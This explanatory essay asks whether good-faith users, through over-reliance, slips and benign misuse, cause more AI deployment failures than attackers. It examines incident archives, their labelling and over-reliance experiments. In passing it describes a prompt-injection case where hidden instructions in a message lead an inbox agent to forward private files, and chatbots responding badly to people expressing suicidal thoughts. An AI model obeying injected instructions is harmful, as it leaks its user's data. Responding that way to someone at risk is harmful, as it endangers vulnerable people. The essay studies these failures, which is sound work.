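# Well-intentioned users as a source of AI deployment failures

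## What counts as a good-faith user and a deployment failure

A good-faith user is someone who uses an AI system for a purpose they believe legitimate, with no wish to harm anyone. Such people often cause harm while trying to do their jobs or look after themselves. They accept an answer they should have checked, use a tool for work it cannot do, paste confidential data into it, or let it act on files and accounts with more freedom than is safe. Attackers use the same systems to defraud or impersonate people. Which group accounts for more of the failures of deployed AI depends a good deal on how the terms are defined. The answer affects how organisations and governments should spend their money, since a filter that blocks fraudsters does little to prevent honest mistakes.

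### A false diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that his medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the record mentioned chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road in "Health City". A medical summariser had spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. A representative of the National Health Service (NHS) called it a one-off human error.

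The summariser is the user, the person who works with the system's output. The practice is the deployer, the organisation or professional that puts an AI system into use. Anima Health is the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The patient, who never used the tool, is an affected third party.

One person can have more than one of these roles. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is a user and, if the answer is bad, also the person who gets hurt. That person is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. By contrast, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts as a deployer anyone who selected,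 operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, including clinics, ordinary users and attackers.

Their guide governs a public archive of AI failures and defines its central term, "AI incident", as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. A case passes the guide's "but-for" test if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system. The London case passes because there would presumably have been no letter without the false summary. Passing the test does not make the system the only cause, or even the main one. Near harm qualifies when something outside the system stops the damage, as when a bank employee halts a transfer to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice.

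A wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident, so when a chatbot's answer causes accidental harm, a reader has nearly always trusted it. Finding that reader does not establish that they were the main cause. If the London summariser had saved the right version, there would probably have been nothing to record, because Atherton and McGregor leave out errors that stay inside private drafting. An archive built on these rules therefore collects cases where people failed to catch a bad output, with almost no evidence of how often they succeed.

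### Two meanings of "misuse"

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, "misuse" has a meaning that has little to do with crime. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, by accepting a machine's output or leaving a task to it when the person should have checked or stepped in. *Disuse* is failing to use automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do.

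Misuse in this sense can involve poor monitoring or skewed decisions. Later writers call the first automation complacency, a drop in watchfulness when a system usually works. They call the second automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss what the machine did not flag. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which nobody on board wanted to run aground. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before the grounding.

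Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which become likely when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of every 100 real faults and goes off wrongly in only 1 of every 100 healthy cases. If one case in a thousand has a fault, then 100,000 cases will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is right about ten times out of eleven, but will also miss nearly every real fault. Abuse can lead to disuse, as when a manager installs such an alarm, or to misuse, as when a manager brings in an AI summariser while cutting the time for reading the originals.

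The London case fits none of the four very well. The summariser read the draft, saw that it was wrong and then saved the wrong file, which was a slip and not over-reliance on Annie. The failures of good-faith users therefore include slips as well as *benign misuse*, which is use by a good-faith user that goes beyond what a system can safely do or is meant for, including relying on it too much.

In AI security, by contrast, "misuse" usually means *malicious misuse*, the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which analyzes incidents from the same archive, limits the category to malicious cases and excludes, for example, students who harm their own learning by using AI for homework. It classifies overtrust under "failures of human oversight", where human oversight means assigning a person to notice and correct the system's errors. Atherton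 and McGregor likewise reserve "misuse" for intentional harm. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) avoids the difficulty by treating overtrust and attack as separate failures with separate remedies.

Patient-safety writing keeps the older sense of "misuse". *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* announces a 2026 ranking by ECRI, an independent American patient-safety organisation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*, ECRI advises patients and clinicians to learn the tools' limits and verify answers with a knowledgeable source. This advice is for people who trust chatbots too much, rather than the criminals that a reader of the security literature could easily picture from ECRI's title.

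Suppose a hospital records ten AI incidents in a year. In seven, staff acted on a wrong answer, and in three, fraudsters used AI to impersonate a doctor. A human-factors researcher would report that misuse caused 70% of the incidents, and a security analyst would report 30%. Both would be correct under their own definitions of misuse, so a newspaper that quoted a figure without its definition could support opposite policies depending on which figure it chose.

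### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The EU AI Act has a third usage, which does not depend on the user's motives. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials, promotional statements and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

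CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* offers a hypothetical case. Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, and someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway. This use is outside the intended purpose but easy to foresee, since Copilot can read documents and the employee has many CVs to review. Health questions are similar. ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026* describes chatbots as neither designed nor regulated for healthcare. Still, any provider could foresee that people would ask chatbots about symptoms.

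Over-reliance is not the same as misuse under the Act. A person can trust a tool far too much while using it for exactly what the provider sold it for. Whether that counts as misuse depends on the conditions the provider wrote down. The Act does not apply to a practice in London, but the case there illustrates the point. Anima Health advertises that its automation can save professionals hours a day, while the NHS representative stressed that a human must review every document. Both can be true if the review is quick, though a quick review presumably catches fewer errors.

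### From honest error to malice

Intent is a matter of degree. Hoffmann divides incidents into intentional and unintentional ones but concedes that many fall in between, resulting from negligence or "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm".

Honest error is at one end of the range, where a person takes reasonable care and still gets something wrong. By the NHS's account, the London summariser case was an honest error. A person is negligent when they take less care than the situation calls for, without deliberately taking a risk. The boundary between the two depends partly on how visible the mistake was. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes an AI note-taker that dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so that a patient was told they had nerve damage. A busy clinician could sign that note after an ordinary glance.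 Overlooking a hospital in "Health City" is harder to excuse because the mistake is easier to see.

West Midlands Police, in England, may have been negligent when it used a false claim invented by Copilot to help justify banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban* reported that the chief constable admitted the error in a letter to members of parliament, after weeks of denying that the force had used AI. The title of *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct relating to its investigation* (2026) refers to an investigation of officers, staff and the former chief constable, which does not establish that anyone breached a professional duty. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in its incident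 monitor, attributes the harm to a malfunction of Copilot. The same event can thus be accurately recorded as a software failure or as a failure to check.

A reckless person, unlike a negligent one, knows of the risk and goes ahead anyway. In June 2025, Nolan reported, health service bosses in England warned doctors and hospitals that unapproved AI software for recording consultations could put patients at risk. A practice that read the warning and kept using such software without doing its own checks would be reckless, even though it would not want to hurt a patient. Malice is the wish to do harm. Hoffmann's examples include users of the online forum 4chan who in 2023 used software from the company ElevenLabs to make hateful and violent voice impersonations of celebrities.

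The definition of a good-faith user given above covers anyone who acts without malice, even recklessly, so a user can act in good faith and still be to blame. This breadth makes the claim about well-intentioned users easier to support. Hoffmann's classification is similarly broad. It counts harm as unintentional when the intentions of developers and deployers are unclear, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

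The hard case is the employee who knowingly breaks a rule in order to work faster. Wes Streeting, as the UK's health minister, said in 2025 that he had heard "down the pub" of clinicians who already used AI to take notes although their practice or hospital trust had not caught up. This is "shadow AI", the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval; the older term "shadow IT" covers any unapproved software or device. The clinicians have a legitimate purpose, since patients need notes, and they wish no harm, but they may know that using the tool is forbidden. Breaking a known rule seems to mean accepting the risk when the rule comes with its reason, as the 2025 warning did. That inference is much weaker when the employee sees only a slow approval form. Such a person is best classed as a good-faith user, and whether their conduct is closer to honest error or recklessness depends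 on what they knew about the danger, not merely about the rule.

People involved in the same incident can also have different intentions, so intent has to be judged for each person rather than for the incident as a whole. Suppose someone lets an AI agent manage their inbox. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending mail, and acts on the results. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions that make the agent forward private files. The harm depended on both the malicious stranger and the inbox's owner, who acted in good faith.

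### What "main source" can mean

The claim that good-faith users are the main source of AI failures has at least three readings, which need different evidence.

It may mean that well-intentioned users figure in the most incidents. Incident archives are the natural evidence for this, but they depend on journalism. Hoffmann warns that they overrepresent striking events and that some harms, such as the effect on education of over-reliance on AI, rarely appear as separate events. For both reasons, the archives probably undercount everyday mistakes. ECRI's ranking cannot fill the gap because it is a judgement about hazards, based on investigations, reporting databases and device tests, rather than a count of incidents.

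The claim may mean that good-faith users cause the most harm when incidents are weighted by severity. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a group's share of incidents can differ sharply from its share of harm. If 95 honest mistakes cost £1,000 each and five attacks cost £100,000 each, good-faith users account for 95% of the incidents and 16% of the loss. Testing this reading requires data on injuries and financial losses, not just a count of incidents, and some estimate of rare disasters that may not have happened yet.

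It may instead mean that good-faith error is the cause whose removal would prevent the most harm. In the London case, either a correct summary or a correctly saved file would have spared the patient the letter, so each error, taken alone, accounts for the whole harm. Shares counted this way need not add up to 100%. The NHS representative pointed to the human slip. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries, which is an argument for fixing the software first.

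MITRE recounts an experiment that bears on that dispute. Researchers put 42 people in a staged fire emergency with a robot that was supposed to lead them to an exit. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 of the 42 kept following it. When nearly nine in ten people make the same mistake, replacing one person with another would prevent very few failures, while changing the robot or the instructions might prevent many. Finding out how many requires comparing the same task with and without the change.

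## What incident records show about intent

Most published counts of AI incidents come from three public archives: the AI Incident Database, which Atherton and McGregor's guide governs; the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository; and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Researchers have sorted these records by intent, main cause and type of risk, but hardly ever by good faith, so anyone who wants the share of good-faith users has to work it out from labels made for other purposes.

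### How a case gets into an archive

Volunteers submit the reports in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people had sent 4,932. Most contributors send in news articles they come across, though some run keyword searches. Editors then check that the material describes a distinct event and group all reports of that event under one entry. By 2026 the database contained 1,460 incidents. The reading habits of fairly few people therefore affect a good deal of what researchers know about AI failures.

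The OECD monitor needs much less human labour. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant material. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. This larger total includes some duplicates because the monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window. The same event can get a second entry if a newspaper returns to the story a week later or a family sues after several months.

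AIAAIC's staff choose their cases by hand, as the editors of the AI Incident Database do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled both archives with the OECD monitor, dropped OECD entries in which no harm had yet happened, and merged duplicates. The resulting collection, the largest, has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The OECD monitor, an automated news feed, supplied 6,129 of these, or about two-thirds, and the two hand-picked archives supplied the other 2,872.

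Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event must pass to reach any of these archives. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The archive must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the archive's definition. Because the chances of passing each filter multiply, small differences between events can grow large. If a fake video of a politician had a 90% chance of passing each filter and a clerk's uncorrected mistake had a 50% chance, the video would have a 53% chance of ending up in the archive and the mistake less than 2%. Such mistakes would have to be about 34 times as common as the videos for the archive to show equal numbers of each. These odds are invented, but the archives probably do miss a larger share of such mistakes than of such videos.

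### How a case gets its label

Language models did most of the labelling behind the figures that people quote. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that passes each incident's reports to Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The model first summarises the incident and assigns it a risk type and a set of causal labels. It then rates the severity of each harm from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace errors.

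Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He gives no such figure for the intent labels. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, a later version of the tracker, reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

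The labels come from a taxonomy that researchers built for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in earlier publications. One label gives the main cause, or "entity", which can be AI, human or other. Another gives the intent, which depends on whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. These categories fit a paper's description of one risk with one cause better than they fit an incident, which usually involves several people who wanted different things.

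### What "unintentional" covers

The AI Incident Database publishes this MIT coding for 988 incidents, of which 560 (57%) are coded as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as other. These figures would support the claim about well-meaning users if "unintentional" meant "caused by a well-meaning user."

"Unintentional" covers defective products and badly designed workplaces as well as honest mistakes by users, so the label alone does not show that a well-intentioned user caused a failure. The definition's example of an unintentional risk is an AI system that develops biases because its training data were incomplete, and no user does anything wrong there. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a robot in an Amazon warehouse that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital. Nobody wanted that to happen, but nothing in the account points to a user who trusted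 the robot too much.

The label "intentional" is also loose. It applies whenever someone expected the outcome while pursuing a goal, which could describe a company that knowingly collects more personal data than it should. The coding has 416 intentional incidents but only 283 in the category "Malicious Actors & Misuse", so at least 133 intentional incidents belong to other categories, such as discrimination or privacy. Some of those may also involve malice, but the label is not enough to tell.

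The main-cause label is more relevant to well-intentioned users. AI is the main cause in 699 incidents (71%), a human in 281 (28%) and something else in 8. "Human" includes developers who choose poor training data and people who design a system to do harm, as well as people who use a system improperly. Good-faith users can be the main cause of at most 281 of the 988 incidents, and of fewer if a fraudster or careless developer caused any of them. The published totals do not combine cause with intent, so on their own they are compatible with any number of unintentional, human-caused incidents from zero to 281.

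The 28% ceiling holds only if the coding puts people's mistakes under "human", and the totals give some reason to doubt that it does. There are 416 intentional incidents but only 289 whose main cause is a human or something other than AI, so at least 127 must be labeled both "intentional" and "AI". In most of these, presumably, a person used an AI tool on purpose, for example to make a fake video, and the model that did the coding labeled the tool as the main cause. It could also overlook the role of a clerk who believed a false summary. The London diabetes letter would plausibly be labeled "unintentional" and "AI", since the software wrote the diagnosis, even though a person saved the wrong file.

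Over-reliance is a subcategory of "Human-Computer Interaction", but it hardly appears in the published coding. The five largest categories account for 948 of the 988 incidents: malicious actors (283), failures and limits of AI systems (261), discrimination (219), misinformation (109) and privacy (76). That leaves at most 40 incidents, or 4%, for human-computer interaction and for social, economic and environmental harms together. The number is probably this low because each incident gets only one category, and a case in which someone acts on a wrong answer can just as well go under misinformation or system failure.

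### Reliance inside the AI failures

The same difficulty affects Hoffmann's study from October 2025, which sorted incidents by how the harm came about. To check that her six mechanisms fitted the full archive, she applied them to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased outputs, contributed to 89 of them. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 38% to 51% for the share in the full archive. Hoffmann calls AI failure "by far the dominant cause of harm", so failures of human oversight, her nearest category to over-reliance, must have been much less common.

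In another 48 incidents, she could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built a harmful one. A sexual deepfake, for example, can come from a general image generator or from an app made for the purpose. Somebody meant harm either way, so these 48 cases do not support the claim about good-faith users. They are a reason to be careful about blaming users for malicious incidents, since in some cases the developer may have been the one who intended harm.

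Hoffmann assumed that doubtful cases were unintentional, so she may have misclassified some reckless or even deliberate conduct. Her conclusion that most incidents arise from unintentional mechanisms depends partly on this assumption. It is also weak evidence about users, because her unintentional mechanisms include harm from systems that work as designed in an unsuitable setting.

In some of the cases she describes as AI failures, people clearly relied on the AI's output. She mentions at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty face-recognition matches, and in each case someone in the police must have acted on the match. She also discusses COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. After one defendant won a shorter sentence on appeal, the judge admitted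 that the software's score had encouraged a harsher sentence. At least on this evidence, the judge used the software in good faith. Either fixing the software or checking its scores more carefully might have prevented the harm, but a reader who sees only the label "AI failure" would think only of fixing the software.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, searched the archive directly for over-reliance. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents, with identical instructions, and counted an incident only if all three labelled it as over-reliance. This produced 147 incidents, or 11%. That share is well above 4%, the maximum possible under the MIT coding, probably because Ibrahim and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about every incident instead of assigning each one to a single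 category.

To check the result, one of the researchers coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. Agreement with the models was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The published accuracy figures imply that the researcher found over-reliance in 26 of the 37 incidents the models had flagged and 11 of the 63 they had not. If those rates held across the archive, the total would be about 310 incidents, or 23%. This estimate is rough, partly because the researchers describe a sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged incidents, while their table shows 37 and 63. It still suggests that the unanimity rule missed more incidents than it wrongly included.

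Neither 11% nor 23% measures the share of good-faith users. The models were instructed to count cases where an organisation left a decision entirely to AI, which is a manager's choice and may leave no user to blame. They were also instructed to exclude privacy violations, so an employee who pasted client records into a chatbot would not appear. Victims of deepfake scams were excluded too, which is sensible because they trust a person they think they recognise and may not know that any AI is involved. The search does make it unlikely that over-reliance alone accounts for most of the incidents in the archive.

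### Deliberate harm in the larger collections

Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, 3,828 (43%) fall in the malicious-actor category, compared with 29% of the 988 incidents in the MIT coding. The newer study's labeling was also more careful. Its main coder, the model Claude Opus 5.5, read the articles linked to each incident and had to support every label with a quotation. Across 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.92.

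High agreement does not help much with identifying over-reliance, however, because the coding rules place many such cases in other categories. A person who deliberately uses AI to harm others belongs in the malicious-actor category. False information that misled someone counts as misinformation, and an agent that deletes files counts as a system failure. A user may have played an essential part in the incident by believing the information or giving the agent too much access, without affecting the label.

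The larger malicious share is partly due to recent growth in malicious use. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a report in TIME, found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Incidents of all kinds had grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Since 2023, deepfake videos have produced more incidents than self-driving vehicles, face recognition and content moderation combined. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which codes the full AI Incident Database, now classes about half of all incidents as intentional. Earlier conclusions that most incidents are unintentional may be out of date.

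The Allmendinger study also matched incidents to company filings to find out whether companies listed in the United States warn investors about the harms their AI systems cause. Among the 1,901 incidents that could be matched, the malicious-actor share was 8% instead of 43%, and the share of system failures was 30% instead of 13%. The lower malicious-actor share could be misread as evidence of users' good faith.

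This drop mostly reflects gaps in the records, not how often people mean harm. Of the 3,828 malicious incidents, 1,706 have no recorded provider or deployer of the AI, so they cannot be matched to a company. Booth found the same gap in the AI Incident Database, where more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton, an editor there, told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reports mention Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the scam. Any study that begins with named companies will therefore undercount attackers. A firm that looks only at complaints about its own product could do the same without noticing.

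The Allmendinger codebook contains a field that comes close to recording intent. For each incident, the coder had to decide whether the harm arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse and, if it was misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. The paper gives no totals for this field, but the public dataset includes it. A total for "misuse by a user" would combine deepfake harassment with honest use of a tool for the wrong job. Removing the malicious-actor cases would leave a fair approximation of benign misuse outside a system's intended purpose, but it would omit over-reliance within that purpose, as when a doctor signs an AI-written note without reading it.

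### What the press leaves out

All these counts depend on what journalists and volunteers notice. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to enter an archive if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously connected with AI, and if it harms an English-speaking individual who has the means to complain. Harm that is slow, spread over many people or hard to trace to AI is unlikely to be recorded. Hoffmann suggests that this bias towards striking events favours cases of deliberate misuse.

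Almost all the failures that the press ignores are small mistakes by good-faith users. A wrong figure in a sales report or a missed line in a medical note seldom makes news, and the person responsible has good reasons to correct it quietly. Often nobody finds out that AI was involved. A chatbot user who takes bad advice at home may never connect it with what happened afterwards. The 28% ceiling and the 11% from the over-reliance search therefore apply only to the archive, and the share in everyday life could be much higher.

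The same argument partly applies to attacks. Criminals do not announce which tools they use, and victims who lose money to a cloned voice may be ashamed to say so or may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Failed attacks are even less likely to be recorded. Archives probably miss a larger proportion of small honest errors than of attacks, because there are so many occasions for small errors, but no one has measured the two proportions. Anyone who corrects for the missing incidents by guessing which kind is more underreported is relying on that guess rather than on the archives.

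### Entries that stand for one person or thousands

Incidents that are counted equally can also be very different. Editors sometimes group related events into one entry when the press covers them as one story. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database therefore covers more harmful events than it has entries.

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations in which someone sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite stories, such as one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The estimated number of harms in the matching entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014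 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the composite stories.

Repetition caused the opposite problem in the OECD monitor. The search found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Counting entries could also distort a comparison between good-faith users and attackers. One entry about a scam network may represent thousands of victims, while a single frightening case of chatbot advice may appear in several entries because newspapers kept covering it.

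### Counts without a denominator

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how dangerous a use of AI is, because it would not show how often that use causes no harm. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors whose product is the number of recorded incidents: how much people use a system, how often a use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. The eightfold rise in reports of malicious actors could come from an eightfold rise in attacks, or from criminals using AI twice as much, with twice as many victims per use and twice as much press attention. Booth reports Atherton's view that growing media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in incidents.

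The self-harm study shows how much the distinction can matter. The people in these conversations were looking for help, so presumably nearly all of them were good-faith users. Mengesha and colleagues started from two sets of figures published by OpenAI. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and newer models gave undesired responses to difficult conversations of this kind less often than older ones. The researchers extended both sets of figures to other chatbots and to users in the United States. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, roughly 2.4 million of them with undesired responses, and about 12 million in 2025, roughly 4 million of them with undesired responses.

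The number of bad conversations therefore rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Conversations had become safer on average, although a count of harms would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous. The estimate is far from certain. ChatGPT's figures may not hold for companion apps popular with teenagers, and after allowing for error in the inputs, the modeled probability that use was growing while risk fell was 59%. Most of the remaining probability went to "unclassifiable", and 10% to a rising rate. Still, comparing 12 archive entries with an estimated 4 million bad conversations gives some idea of how little reaches the archives, even if most of those conversations did not end in physical injury.

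The researchers could establish even less about deliberate harm. They could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not report how often they try. For voice-clone fraud, they had to use a crude measure of how many people might be exposed, rather than the number fraudsters actually target. There is therefore currently no sound way to compare the rate of harm from good-faith use with the rate from attacks.

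The rates at which individual attackers and good-faith users cause harm would not be enough to show which group causes more, because there are far more good-faith users. Suppose a million users include 1,000 attackers, each attacker causes one harm a year, and one in 500 good-faith users does. Attackers are then 500 times as dangerous per person, but they cause 1,000 harms a year while good-faith users cause about 2,000. If the good-faith rate were one in 2,000, attackers would cause about twice as many harms as good-faith users. Which group causes more harm therefore depends on the small error rate among good-faith users, which no incident archive can supply.

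### What a decisive dataset would have to record

A better dataset would record intent separately for each person or organisation involved. The London letter would have one entry for the person who saved the wrong file, another for the practice that chose the tool and a third for the company that built it. Each entry would need evidence of what the person or organisation wanted and what they knew about the risk. Records of some incidents, such as prompt injections, would then include both a good-faith user and an attacker, whereas a coder who must choose one main cause has to leave one of them out.

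A coding scheme would also have to record what the good-faith user did. Believing a wrong answer, using a tool outside its purpose, pasting in confidential data, granting too much access and saving the wrong file all need different remedies. Some existing schemes have useful fields for this. The one Allmendinger and colleagues used records whether a person approved the system's output before it took effect, so a reader could find wrong outputs that had passed a human check. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a security vendor's catalogue of incidents with AI agents, separates attacks from failures that no adversary triggered. A failure without an adversary is not necessarily the user's mistake, so a coder would have to judge whether the user could probably have prevented the harm by acting differently, and make the same judgment about the provider and the deployer.

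The hardest requirement is to include uses in which nothing went wrong. A medical practice might compare 1,000 randomly chosen AI summaries with the original letters. If 40 contained errors and staff caught 38, then two errors reached patients' records, or one in 500 summaries, and staff missed 5% of the errors. An incident archive would contain at most those two, so it could not show whether few errors got through because the tool was accurate or because the staff were careful. The equivalent for attacks would be a count of attempts, including those that a bank or an email filter stopped, and an estimate of how many nobody detected.

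Compulsory reporting is unlikely to show soon how common well-intentioned mistakes are. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine these reports or make them public. They describe the laws in California and New York as even narrower, covering only a few leading developers and only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control. An ordinary mistake in an office or a doctor's surgery would usually fall below all these thresholds. Measuring how common such mistakes are would require random samples of ordinary work and enough protection for staff that they have no reason to hide their errors.

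## How over-trust turns a wrong answer into a harmful decision

Experiments can record the times when someone catches an AI system's mistake, which incident archives leave out. Researchers show participants a set of AI answers, some of them wrong, and count how often participants accept wrong answers, reject wrong answers, and reject correct ones. Many recent experiments test doctors on cases with known answers, so researchers can compare the harm from over-relying on AI advice with the benefit of the same advice.

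### The steps from error to harm

An AI error harms someone only after several things happen. The system produces a wrong answer that looks plausible. The person who receives it accepts it without checking, or checks it and misses the mistake. Someone then acts on it, as when a pharmacist dispenses the wrong drug or a lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, its user checks half of its answers, and a check catches 80% of the errors. The user then accepts a wrong answer in 3% of cases. If half of those answers affect a decision, 1.5% of all uses end in a bad decision. Checking every answer would reduce that to 0.5%, the same improvement as cutting the tool's error rate to a third.

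This calculation wrongly assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants marked correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors.

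Participants caught 82% of the errors where the statement garbled a number, and about 77% of those where it gave a real number from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules.

An update that removes only the obvious errors may therefore help less than it seems to. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month, half of them garbled numbers and half of them breaches of the rules. At the catch rates above, about 44 errors get past the user. If an update removes every garbled number, the tool makes half as many errors, but the number that get past the user falls by only about a fifth, to about 35.

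A language model can also mislead people by sounding surer than the evidence allows, even when its facts are right. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. Adding a one-sentence request to reconsider cause and effect brought the warning back in at least 71% of cases for every model.

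A manager about to act is thus much less likely to see the warning than a researcher who is not. Okumura tested the models, not their readers, so any effect on decisions is an inference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise treats the idea that fluent language increases over-reliance as plausible but untested.

### False statements and missing ones

A user makes an *error of commission* by following a wrong output, as when a doctor treats a patient for diabetes that an AI summary invented. Missing a problem that the system did not flag is an *error of omission*, as when a doctor prescribes penicillin because the summary left out an allergy.

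Omissions usually take more work to check for than false statements. A doctor can check a statement in the summary by looking for it in the original letter, but has to read the whole letter to find out whether the summary left something out, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Someone who carefully checks everything on the screen can still miss every omission. Recent experiments with doctors mostly present right or wrong answers, so they measure errors of commission, and much less is known about omissions by language models.

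In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automation complacency and bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone who monitors a system that is nearly always right learns little from each check, while a ringing phone or a waiting patient needs a response now, so attention goes to the task that seems to need it. A driver whose car usually steers well may likewise come to look away from the road.

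Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Their review predates today's language models, but if its conclusions still hold, telling staff to check everything will achieve little unless their other work is reduced.

### Two measures of reliance

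Two rates show whether people trust an AI system too much or too little, because they cover only the cases in which the person and the system disagree and one of them is right. A single accuracy score doesn't show this.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

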